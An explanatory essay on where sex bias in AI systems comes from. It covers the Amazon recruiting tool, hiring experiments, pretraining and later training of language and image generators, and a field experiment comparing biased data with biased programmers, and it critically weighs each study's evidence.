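The most famous case of sex bias in hiring software is an Amazon tool described in a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

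By 2015, Amazon had realised that its models did not treat women and men equally for software jobs and other technical posts. They penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms that had caused trouble, but it could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

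Dastin relied on five anonymous sources. Amazon told him that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. His sources also said the project failed because the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Later accounts often omit this second reason.

The article attributes the bias to most past applicants being men. That may be right, but a shortage of women is not enough to explain why a model would penalise the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to a company, which hires 10% of each. Penalising the word would not improve a model's predictions of who was hired. If the company instead hires 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the word predicts rejection. Adding more women to the data would not help, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

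The shortage alone could be enough if the developers trained the models to look for résumés that resembled typical past applications. Most of those came from men, so a résumé with the word "women's" would look unusual. The article does not explain exactly what the models had to predict, so either account could be correct. It also gives no figures for how much lower women scored, and no experiment in which anyone retrained the models on different data.

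### Can a model correct the bias in its own training data?

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a model trained on biased decisions can be less biased than the people who made them, provided that those people were inconsistent enough. A recruiter who normally rejects a certain kind of applicant may accept one on a whim or in a good mood. Those exceptions show how well such applicants do when they get a chance.

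Cowgill's mathematical model has a better and a worse type of candidate, and a recruiter who is biased against the better type. To apply it to sex, suppose that a recruiter must repeatedly choose between a woman with a 60% chance of passing an interview and a man with a 30% chance. The recruiter prefers men but sometimes picks the woman. The company records only whether each person received a job offer, not who had an interview. A model trained on these records will estimate:

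- woman's chance of an offer = (share of times the recruiter picks her) × 60%
- man's chance of an offer = (share of times the recruiter picks him) × 30%

The model then always picks the candidate with the higher estimate:

| Recruiter picks the woman | Woman's estimate | Man's estimate | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 0% | 30% | The man |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | The man |
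| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | The woman |

In this example, a recruiter who picks the woman more than one third of the time supplies enough evidence for the model to correct the bias. Below one third, the model makes the bias worse. The recruiter in the second row picks the woman one time in five, but the model never picks her, because it removes the inconsistency in the recruiter's choices.

When one candidate is much better than the other, less inconsistency from the recruiter is enough for the model to pick the better one. If the woman had a 90% chance of passing and the man 10%, the model would pick her as long as the recruiter had done so more than 10% of the time. But if the two were equally good, the recruiter would have to have picked her more than 50% of the time, which a recruiter biased against women by definition does not do. The mechanism can therefore help women whom recruiters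 pass over in favour of weaker men, but it cannot produce equal treatment of equally good candidates from these records. Developers might do better if the company also recorded who had an interview, because developers could then compare pass rates directly.

Cowgill adds that if the interviewers are biased too, and mark women down, the records understate how well women perform. Past a certain level of bias in the marking, no amount of inconsistency in the selection will help.

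He also ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on its past applications to predict who would receive an offer, generally without using names or demographic data. About 40,000 people then applied, and the model gave some 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 automatically got an interview, while human screeners evaluated the other half as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

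Candidates whom only the model favoured were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than those whom both the model and the human screeners favoured. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured mainly by lines of code added or deleted.

These results show that a model trained on human decisions can choose better than the humans did, but they are much weaker evidence about sex bias. Cowgill writes in his introduction that the model increased the hiring of women and other non-traditional candidates, but his draft contains no figures for women. Its sections on differences between groups and on the role of inconsistency have headings but no text.

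One of his theoretical points is that a model can penalise a group and still help its members, if human recruiters penalised them more. In the Amazon case, the low weight given to the word "women's" shows that the models were biased, but not whether women would have done better or worse with Amazon's recruiters alone. Finding out would require comparing the models' and the recruiters' decisions on the same applicants.

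### Showing recruiters an AI score

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, made a comparison of this kind. They advertised a real job for a web developer and asked about 500 people who worked in the American technology industry to rate the applicants. Each person rated two women and two men from 0 to 100, using their answers to interview questions and a short profile. The researchers assigned the evaluators at random to one of three conditions:

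| What evaluators saw | Men's lead over women (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First names | 2.90 | 0.03 |
| First names and a score from commercial AI software | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| No names | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The software had given women and men similar scores, averaging 32 and 30. Only 8% of evaluators' ratings were within five points of the software's, so evaluators did not simply copy its scores. The scores made the most difference to evaluators who believed that men are better web developers. These evaluators rated women 5.6 points below men when they had no AI score, and the difference was 0.6 points when they had one.

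The researchers conclude that the AI scores closed the gap, which was significant in one condition but not in the other. To support that conclusion, the two gaps would need to differ significantly from each other. On average they did not (p = 0.22), but they did at the 90th percentile of ratings (p = 0.02). The difference among top ratings may matter more because employers usually interview only the best candidates.

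The software also affected who applied. When the researchers told applicants that AI would assess them, the share of women who completed the application rose by 18 percentage points, and the share of men fell by 13. Survey answers suggest that women expected less bias from AI than from people.

The effect on hiring depends on how biased the software is. The researchers estimated that it would have to mark women down by about 25% before fewer women reached the very top of the ratings than without AI. This assumes that evaluators would trust biased scores as much as unbiased ones. The vendor says that it tests its models for bias and updates them if it finds any, but it keeps the details secret. The experiment therefore cannot show whether balanced data, better labels or something else made the scores for women and men so similar.

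A newer experiment suggests that hiring software can also favour women relative to human recruiters. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had both professional recruiters and a widely used commercial tool assess 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The tool gave women higher scores than the recruiters did and gave men lower ones. The share of women on its shortlists was over ten percentage points higher.

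This could mean that the tool corrected a bias against women or that it introduced one against men. Its scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would be doing well in the job market a year later. That supports the idea that it corrected a bias, but a tool can predict better overall and still score one sex too highly. The same technology also put women at a disadvantage, because they were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete interviews in which applicants record their answers without an interviewer present.

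### When does balancing help?

The face recognition experiments show that a shortage of photographs of women explains only part of the accuracy gap between women and men. Balancing the training data can correct this shortage and help a model learn to tell women apart, but it does not help when hair hides part of the face. Developers who want equal accuracy could train a model on more photographs of women than of men, as in the mixtures with 75% women, but they would have to find the right ratio by experiment and might lose some accuracy for men.

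In face and speech recognition, the right answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of women. Two photographs either show the same person or do not, and a transcript can be checked against the recording, so new examples of women are likely to have correct labels. In hiring, the label is often a recruiter's past decision, which may be biased.

Employers could train their models on job performance instead, but they can measure performance only among the people they hired. The data therefore contain no evidence about the women they turned away.

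## Where do text and image generators get their sex bias?

Amazon's recruiting models learned from one company's records, whereas today's text and image generators are trained first on huge collections of text or pictures, then trained further to shape how they respond. Sex bias can enter at either stage, and it does not always favour the same sex. Many recent language models favour women when they assess job applicants, yet they hardly ever make a talking animal in a children's story female.

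### The two stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns from billions of words to predict each next word from the ones before it. If the text usually calls engineers "he", the model makes fewer errors by predicting "he" in a sentence about an engineer. An image generator learns from captioned pictures, so it can pick up similar patterns from photographs of engineers.

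A pretrained language model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further, often with three kinds of material:

- Example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.
- Ratings of answers. People compare pairs of answers, or another model compares them using written rules. Developers can train the model on these comparisons directly, or use them to build a reward model, which scores new answers during training.
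- Tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems.

Raters who prefer stereotyped answers can pass the stereotype on to the model, while those who penalise stereotypes very strictly might teach it to favour women. Researchers can only find out which stage produced a bias by changing the training text or by comparing copies of the model from before and after the later training. Companies seldom release what this requires, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

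### Changing the pronouns in pretraining text

Early evidence came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) cites two well-known examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues named their 2016 paper after the analogy "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". In 2018, Garg and colleagues used embeddings to measure a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes. This work linked stereotypes in models to patterns in text, but it predates chatbots.

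In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested the link in larger language models by changing the training text. They had saved copies of their models throughout pretraining, along with the exact order of the text, so they could rerun the end of training with a single change. They did this for four models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They repeated the last 7% of training, about 21 billion tokens (words and parts of words), with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried the same change over the last 21%.

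The researchers used two tests of stereotyping. In their version of WinoBias, the model chooses a pronoun for a person with a particular job, and the score is how often it picks the stereotyped one. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more probable than a less stereotyped version.

The change reduced stereotyping on both tests and at every model size. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite. General language ability hardly changed. The retrained models differed from the originals only in the pronouns they had learned from, so this experiment traces part of the bias to pretraining text.

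However, replacing nearly all masculine pronouns is an extreme change and does not show what balanced text would do. It may also have given the models a general preference for "she". On a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, a model that always chooses "she" will match the stereotype half the time and score as unbiased. That could explain some of the improvement, but not the reversal in the largest model. Biderman and colleagues also note that the CrowS-Pairs results were noisy, perhaps because the test is unreliable. The models were small even for 2023 and had no later training, so they are a poor guide to how current chatbots behave.

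In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues picked test questions on which a model showed gender bias, found the training documents that mentioned the professions in those questions, and swapped the gender of the pronouns in only those documents. They then retrained the model from an earlier copy. They conclude that current methods of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases. Some of the stereotype may come from text that never names the profession, which would make the stereotype hard to remove by editing the training data.

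### Women, men and age

Stereotypes about age can be checked against people's true ages. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Some of the difference was real, since female celebrities pictured on the film website IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger in their pictures than male ones. But Google Images also showed women as younger than men in the production and service industries, where census data show they are older.

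The researchers found the same association in text. They measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, linked 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", with gender and age. The more strongly the model linked a category with men, the more strongly it linked that category with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. OpenAI had only pretrained this model, so later training cannot be the cause.

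In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. The women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. The model then scored the résumés out of 100. Older applicants got higher scores, but each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, a difference of only 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men, so the bias disadvantaged young men and older women.

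GPT-4o mini could well have learned this association from web text, but its later training is another possible source. The researchers changed neither stage of training. Their résumé test measures only the model's output, and they do not identify what caused the association.

### Language models that favour women

Most recent tests of language models in hiring have found that they favour women, although *Gender Shades* and the Amazon case led many people to expect hiring software to favour men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the audit with 48,048 pairs of matching job profiles, covers 13 models on gender. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called men back 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the 12 later models called women back more often, by between 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap.

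The preference also appears outside American job adverts. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all gave higher scores to candidates with female names. Llama 3.3 70B also scored them higher, but not significantly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases, all favouring women, across three tasks and six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. However, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant demographic differences in their audit of jobs, loans and medical triage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than those in these studies.

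*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* describes a reversal between model generations and suggests that changes in later training caused it, but it uses a single model to represent the earlier generation. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4, for a thesis completed in 2024. Across all their models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés. At least some of the preference for women therefore predates the past two years.

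Gerszberg and colleagues also asked the models what salary each candidate should get. On average, every model except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested less for women than for men, although the gap across all industries was under three cents in the dollar. A company that used such a model to select staff and set pay could favour women when hiring and men when setting salaries.

All these audits measure output. *Biases in the Blind Spot* hypothesizes that training models to avoid unfair outcomes for disadvantaged groups has overcorrected, but an audit of finished models cannot test this.

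### Comparing models before and after later training

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) comes closer to a test by comparing 20 models that had later training with nine that did not. The models assessed invented candidates for 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each candidate's gender and qualifications. Models with later training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. When researchers have sent fictitious applications to real employers, women have had an advantage of about 4%.

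In ten pairs of models in the study, both models had the same design but only one had later training. Later training increased the advantage for women in these pairs by 396%, a large percentage because the initial advantage was small. The paper's figures imply that the pretrained models chose women about 3% more often than men, and the models with later training about 13% more often.

The pretrained models gave almost no weight to anything in the profiles. Later training increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%, so part of the rise in the preference for women may reflect a general increase in how much the models used the profiles. Compared with the weight on qualifications, the weight on being female rose by only about 10% to 50%. Later training therefore seems more likely to have amplified a small existing preference than to have created a new one.

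Wang and colleagues can identify the stage that increased the preference, but not the material in that stage responsible for the increase. Other evidence suggests the effect varies a great deal between models. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), later training made models only about 1.1% to 1.5% more likely to call back female and Black applicants, and a few unusual models accounted for most of that shift. In one of them, Nemotron Nano 3, the advantage for women rose from 3.3% to 9.8%. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that later training raised the level of expertise in models' answers but left the ranking of demographic groups largely unchanged.

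### One model at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training. The Allen Institute for AI, which built it, publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The researchers had four copies write 9,600 short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts gave each worker's job and education but not their gender, and a separate program determined which gender each story implied.

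The odds of a female character rose after every stage:

| Latest stage of training | Odds of a woman, compared with the pretrained model | 95% confidence interval | Share of women if the pretrained model had chosen 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| Comparisons of answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| Tasks that a program can mark | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

Most of the change came with the example answers, and the confidence intervals are too wide to show that the next two stages added anything. The first step is also the hardest to interpret because the prompts differed. A pretrained model cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to continue, but they told the other three copies to write a story. This difference could account for some of the increase.

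Later training made the model choose women more often but did not remove its stereotypes about particular jobs. It still chose a woman far more often for a secretary than for a carpenter. In nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered, even the pretrained model chose a woman more often than the occupation's share of women in the US workforce would suggest, so it was not simply biased towards men.

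The researchers then looked for an explanation in the model's about 2.1 million example answers. Feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones, and the passages mentioning the 15 occupations were mostly about men. Neither finding explains why the model wrote about more women. Someone who had only counted the women and men in these answers could easily have predicted the wrong result.

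Ratings are another possible source of bias. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found gender bias in reward models trained on several open collections of ratings. But *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that reward models do not all lean towards the same sex. On one test of gender and occupation, six of 16 models leaned towards men, four towards women and six towards neither. On another test, 12 of the same 16 preferred stereotyped text and none preferred the reverse. If companies' own reward models are similar, ordinary ratings would not explain why so many chatbots favour women in hiring. Companies may use other material to correct for bias, but they rarely publish it.

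### Female characters in animal stories

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, chose animal stories partly because developers who want to prevent stereotypes about doctors or engineers may not think of talking animals. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They varied the animal, the destination and the randomness of the output, and collected 23,800 stories.

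The main character was female in 2.2% of the stories and male in 40.6%. In the rest, the model called the animal "it" or repeated its name. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.1 and OLMo 3 7B Instruct. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models now have successors. The newer GPT-5.1 was less balanced than GPT-4o. It made 65.2% of its characters male, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4o, and created even fewer females.

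Finkley and colleagues compared these results with a survey in which 1,327 people completed almost the same story. The survey sent every animal to a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories:

| | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Models | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |

The models wrote about fewer male animals than people did, and far fewer female ones. When a character had a gender, it was male 92% of the time in the models' writing and 75% of the time in people's. The survey reached people through a data journalism website, its email list and social media, so its respondents may not be typical.

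The researchers suspect that developers have trained models to use neutral language to avoid bias, and that this has left fewer female characters. But neutral language alone cannot explain the result. If the models had started with the same mix of genders as people and replaced "he" and "she" with "it" equally often, their stories would still have about three males for every female. The river stories had 11. Either the models replaced "she" more often than "he", or they started with a stronger male default than people.

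In *'Virtually Absent'*, a ScienceAlert news article (Nield, 2026), senior author Melanie Walsh calls the explanation a hypothesis because most of the models are proprietary. OLMo 3, which is not proprietary, made 11.5% of its animals male and 3.2% female, even though Gadhia and colleagues found that its 7B version assumed more women in most human jobs than workforce data would suggest. This contrast fits the idea that corrections for human jobs do not carry over to animals. Running the animal prompt on copies of OLMo 3 saved during training would show whether later training removed the female characters or they were already missing.

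### Medical text

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, covers 24 studies published up to July 2024. Sixteen looked for gender bias and 15 found it. The exception tested how GPT-4 recognises emotions. In one of the 15, GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters that described men as more assertive and independent, and women in more communal terms.

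A count of 15 out of 16 does not measure how large or harmful the biases were. The reviewers warn that researchers may be less likely to publish negative results. Seven of the 24 studies either handled confounding factors (other differences that could explain a result) poorly or did not report clearly how they handled them. Most of the models were versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or BERT, a language model from 2018, and all of these are now obsolete. Newer evidence is more mixed. For example, Young and Matthews found no consistent difference between women's and men's pain ratings across 17 models.

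Models can also produce different results from the same text, as Gemma and Llama 3 did in Rickman's audit of care records, so the records alone cannot fully explain the results. Like most of the studies in the review, the audit measures output. The two models differed in their pretraining text, later training and design, so comparing them does not identify the source of the bias.

### Pictures of intensive care doctors

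Image generators also differ sharply from each other. Choi, Chung and Sun (2026), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, asked three of them for pictures of a critical care physician for adult or paediatric patients. They collected 300 pictures of each kind from each generator in July and August 2024. Two reviewers then judged the sex of the person in every picture, and the researchers compared the results with figures for fully trained US specialists:

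| Share of women | US specialists | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6.0 | Stable Diffusion 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult critical care | 27.3% | 78.3% | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| Paediatric critical care | 49.6% | 77.3% | 20.7% | 60.3% |

Midjourney and Stable Diffusion showed more women in paediatric care than in adult care, as in real hospitals. DALL-E 3 showed nearly the same share of women in both. A general instruction to depict more women could produce this result, whereas a model that only copied patterns from photographs should reflect some of the difference between the specialties. Choi and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI may have adjusted the system to improve representation, but add that unrepresentative training pictures could also be the cause and that the mechanism is not public.

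All three generators now have newer versions, and the results for a single version may not be stable. An earlier study by Gisselbaek and colleagues found that Midjourney 6.0 depicted too many women among critical care physicians, while Choi and colleagues found that the same version depicted too few. Different prompts or workforce figures may explain the conflict. Choi and colleagues used one prompt wording throughout, so their percentages may not hold for others.

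### Are developers' corrections a form of biased data?

If training data means any examples from which a model learns, then it includes example answers and ratings, and any bias that comes from them comes from training data. Some corrections would still not involve training data. For example, a company can add a hidden instruction to a user's prompt, asking the model to vary the sex of the people in a picture, without training the model further.

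Counting ratings and example answers as training data also changes the meaning of the claim that bias comes from training data. The claim usually means that developers accept a skewed record of the world and pass it on. When a correction overshoots, the skew comes from an attempt to fix that record. The two problems also need different remedies. More text about women in professional jobs might weaken a stereotype from pretraining, but it would not reduce a model's existing bias in favor of female applicants and might increase it.

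Whether a correction has gone too far depends on the benchmark. When two applicants are identical except for their sex, equal treatment is the obvious standard, and a consistent preference for women is a bias against men. For pictures of doctors, as for the image search for "CEO", developers could defend matching the current workforce or showing an even split, but few would deliberately aim for 78% women in both specialties.

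It is plausible that corrections cause the preference for women in hiring, but this is still largely untested. Researchers could test it by repeating the later training of an open model such as OLMo 3, replacing the examples that discuss the treatment of women and men with the same number of unrelated examples, and then running the same hiring test on both versions. If the preference disappeared, the corrections would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the cause would have to be in the pretraining text or the rest of the later training.

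## What did the experiment comparing biased data with biased programmers find?

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested the effects of both the training data and the people who build the model. The researchers gave about 400 programmers the same prediction task, randomly varied the data and advice they received, and compared the finished models. The training data affected bias the most. There was no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with little implicit bias wrote less biased code than other programmers.

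Hall and Ellis cite this field experiment to support the claims about both data and teams. It supports the claim about data much better than the one about teams.

### The programmers and their task

About 80% of the programmers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. More than half of these students had graduated, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The other programmers were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years of experience, whom the researchers recruited through an online platform. Overall, 29% of the programmers were women. About half were East Asian, 28% were White, 15% were Indian and only about 5% were Black or Latino.

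Each programmer had to build a model that predicted how well people would do in a mathematics test from biographical details like those on a job application. The data came from PIAAC, an international survey in which adults take standardised tests of skills such as numeracy. Each model predicted the scores of 20,000 people who were not in its training data, making 8.2 million predictions in total across all the models.

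PIAAC has scores for a representative sample of adults, whereas most hiring data show performance only for the people a company hired. The researchers could therefore compare every prediction with an actual score.

### Four versions of the assignment

The researchers assigned each programmer at random to one of four groups:

| Group | Training data | Reminder about bias | Technical guide |
|---|---|---|---|
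| Control | Flawed | No | No |
| Better data | Representative | No | No |
| Reminder | Flawed | Yes | No |
| Reminder and guide | Flawed | Yes | Yes |

The flaw was sample selection bias, meaning the people in the training data were unrepresentative of the people whose scores the model had to predict. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the registered plan for the experiment, describes a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.

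The reminder was a non-technical note that algorithms can be biased. The guide was a short, jargon-free paper on ways to correct for an unrepresentative sample. One of its two sources introduced SMOTE, a technique for creating artificial records, which Straw and colleagues later applied to heart disease. The other covered weighting, in which some examples count for more than others during training. If women make up 20% of a sample but 50% of the population, a programmer can count each woman 2.5 times and each man 0.625 times.

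Weighting cannot make up for people who are missing from a sample altogether. If the sample leaves out women with high scores, giving the remaining women extra weight could make a model underestimate women even more. A programmer therefore has to understand how the sample is flawed before choosing a remedy.

The researchers also randomly varied the rewards within each group. According to the registered plan, students had to reach an accuracy threshold to pass the assignment and could earn extra credit for doing better. There were two possible thresholds and two levels of extra credit. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

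All these rewards depended on accuracy in a representative sample, so programmers with flawed training data stood to gain by correcting the flaw. Developers in a company may not have this incentive, because their test data often come from the same source as their training data and have the same flaw. A model that corrects for the flaw may therefore look worse in testing.

### Two checks for bias

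The researchers could compare a model's predictions with real test scores to see whether it underestimated women more than men. They also ran a counterfactual audit. The models received gender as an input, so the researchers could change it directly instead of relying on first names.

An accurate model can fail the audit. *Cognitive Skills among Adults*, an analysis of the same survey, reports widespread numeracy gaps in favour of men across 34 countries. Suppose men score 10 points higher on average than women with otherwise identical applications. A model that predicts 10 points more for men will be right on average about both sexes but will fail the audit. A model that does not use gender will pass, but with equal numbers of women and men, it will overestimate women's scores by 5 points on average and underestimate men's by 5. An employer might still prefer the second model because it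 gives the same prediction to applicants who differ only in gender.

The published paper is a four-page summary that refers readers to a longer manuscript for the full results. Cowgill and colleagues do not report the audit's results separately in the summary, so it is unclear which check each of their statements about bias is based on. The only effect size they give there concerns the programmers' effort.

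### Better data and greater effort

Programmers with representative data built less biased models than programmers with flawed data. Because the programmers were randomly assigned their data, this is strong evidence that the data caused the difference.

About two thirds of the benefit came directly from the data. The other third arose because programmers with better data spent more hours on their models and responded more to the size of the reward. The researchers think this is because an extra hour of work improves a model more when the data are good.

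The experiments with X-rays and face recognition measure the direct effect of the data and leave out any change in how hard developers work. If the same proportions applied there, those experiments would capture only two thirds of the benefit of better data. But the one-third share attributed to effort is uncertain. The researchers assigned data and rewards at random, but not working hours, so separating the effect of effort from that of the data requires further assumptions.

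Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, an account of a talk by Cowgill, writes that both biased data and biased programmers affected the results, because data, effort and incentives reinforce each other. Calling the programmers biased could mislead, because those who put in fewer hours when their data are poor contribute to a worse model but need not be prejudiced or similar to each other.

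### Did women write less biased code?

The researchers compared models by the gender and ethnicity of their programmers. They also gave the programmers an Implicit Association Test (IAT) on gender and careers, which uses the speed at which people sort words to estimate how strongly they associate men with careers. Less biased code was not associated with any gender or ethnic group, or with a low implicit bias score.

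This counts against Leavy's idea that people who may be harmed by bias are more likely to notice and fix it. If she were right, we would expect women to have built models with less bias against women, at least when they had flawed data to correct.

The evidence is too weak to rule out a difference. If 29% of the 400 programmers were women, there were about 116 women, or 29 in each group with an even split. Only about 20 programmers were Black or Latino. Without confidence intervals, "no evidence" could mean that the groups performed almost identically or that the experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference.

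The researchers also could not assign gender at random. Women who choose a machine learning bootcamp may differ in experience or ability from the men who do, and such differences could hide an effect of gender or create a false one. Most of the programmers were learning the same methods on the same course, which may have made the women's and men's models more alike than those of programmers who trained in different places.

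### How a reminder can improve accuracy but not reduce bias

The simple reminder made models more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. These are the two parts of a model's average squared error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

An error here is the predicted score minus the real one. Bias is the average error, and variance measures how widely the errors spread around that average. The formula holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation from it. Squaring this sum gives the squared bias, the squared deviation and twice the product of the bias and the deviation. The last term averages to zero because positive and negative deviations cancel out.

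Suppose that two programmers each predict the scores of the same four women:

| | Errors | Bias | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reminder | −30, −20, 0, +10 | −10 | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| With a reminder | −20, −15, −5, 0 | −10 | 100 | 62.5 | 162.5 |

The second model's average squared error is less than half the first's, but both underestimate the women by 10 points on average. If both are right on average about men, they have the same sex bias. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reminder had worked.

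The researchers do not explain in the summary why a reminder would reduce variance. The reminder may have made programmers more careful in general, so that they tested their models more thoroughly and avoided large mistakes. If so, any prompt to check their work might have had the same effect, even without mentioning bias.

Programmers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and the resulting models were worse than those of programmers who had received only the reminder. Perhaps the guide took time away from other work, or programmers attempted a correction and made mistakes.

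The first of these findings may overstate what the guide can do. The guide was assigned at random, but people who understood a paper on statistical correction were probably better programmers to begin with, and might have built less biased models without it. A fair test would compare everyone who received the guide with everyone who received only the reminder, including those who ignored the advice. If most people do not use a guide, its average effect can be small or negative even when the method it recommends works.

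### What averaging two models can do

Women's models were not detectably less biased than men's, but errors tended to be correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. When one man's model overestimated someone's score, another man's model was more likely to overestimate it too. Averaging predictions from a man's and a woman's models improved accuracy because their errors overlapped less than those of two men's models.

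The size of the gain depends on the correlation between the errors. Take two models with no bias, each with error variance *v*, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. The variance of their average is:

(*v* + *v* + 2*rv*) / 4 = *v* × (1 + *r*) / 2

Averaging leaves 0.9 of the original variance if *r* is 0.8, and 0.6 if *r* is 0.2. Two models that make exactly the same errors have an *r* of 1, so averaging them does not reduce the variance.

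Averaging cannot remove a bias that both models share. If each underestimates women by 10 points on average, so does their average. With the bias and variance of the first model in the previous example, the results would be:

| | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| Average of two, *r* = 0.8 | 100 | 225 | 325 |
| Average of two, *r* = 0.2 | 100 | 150 | 250 |

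These correlations are illustrative, because the summary does not include the real ones. Cowgill and colleagues describe a woman's model as adding "uncorrelated information" to a man's, but the models' errors are unlikely to be completely uncorrelated. If someone does poorly in the test because of a bad day, every model will tend to overestimate that person's score.

Averaging would reduce bias if one model underestimated women and the other overestimated them, since errors of −10 and +10 average to zero. The researchers do not report that men's and women's models differed in this way. They found an improvement in accuracy, and a company could perhaps get a similar one by averaging the models of two men who used different methods.

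Press coverage blurred this distinction. VentureBeat, a technology news site, corrected its headline and article after misinterpreting the findings, but the article's web address still describes white men as the worst at reducing AI bias. The corrected text acknowledges that individual programmers were about equally biased, yet still concludes that more diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases". The finding about correlated errors fits the idea that similar people share blind spots, but it concerns errors of all kinds. A shared blind spot about which older workers are good at mathematics, for example, need not disadvantage women.

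The programmers in the experiment worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. A real team usually builds one model together, and its members may persuade each other, divide up the work or defer to the most senior person. Discussion could help a team find errors that averaging would only reduce, or it could lead everyone to make the same mistake.

### A flaw that the researchers chose

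The researchers compared the effect of a flaw they put into the data with the effect of existing differences between programmers. The conclusion that biased predictions come "mostly" from biased data therefore depends on how severe they made the flaw. A severe enough flaw would have made the data matter more than almost anything else, so the experiment cannot show what share of sex bias in ordinary AI systems comes from data.

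The direction of the bias also depends on the flaw in the data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows with a mathematical model that discrimination in who enters a dataset can make an algorithm trained on it favour the group discriminated against. In the paper's example, police officers who are biased against African Americans search them on weaker grounds, so fewer of those searches find anything illegal. An algorithm trained on the search records then learns that African Americans are less likely to be carrying something illegal.

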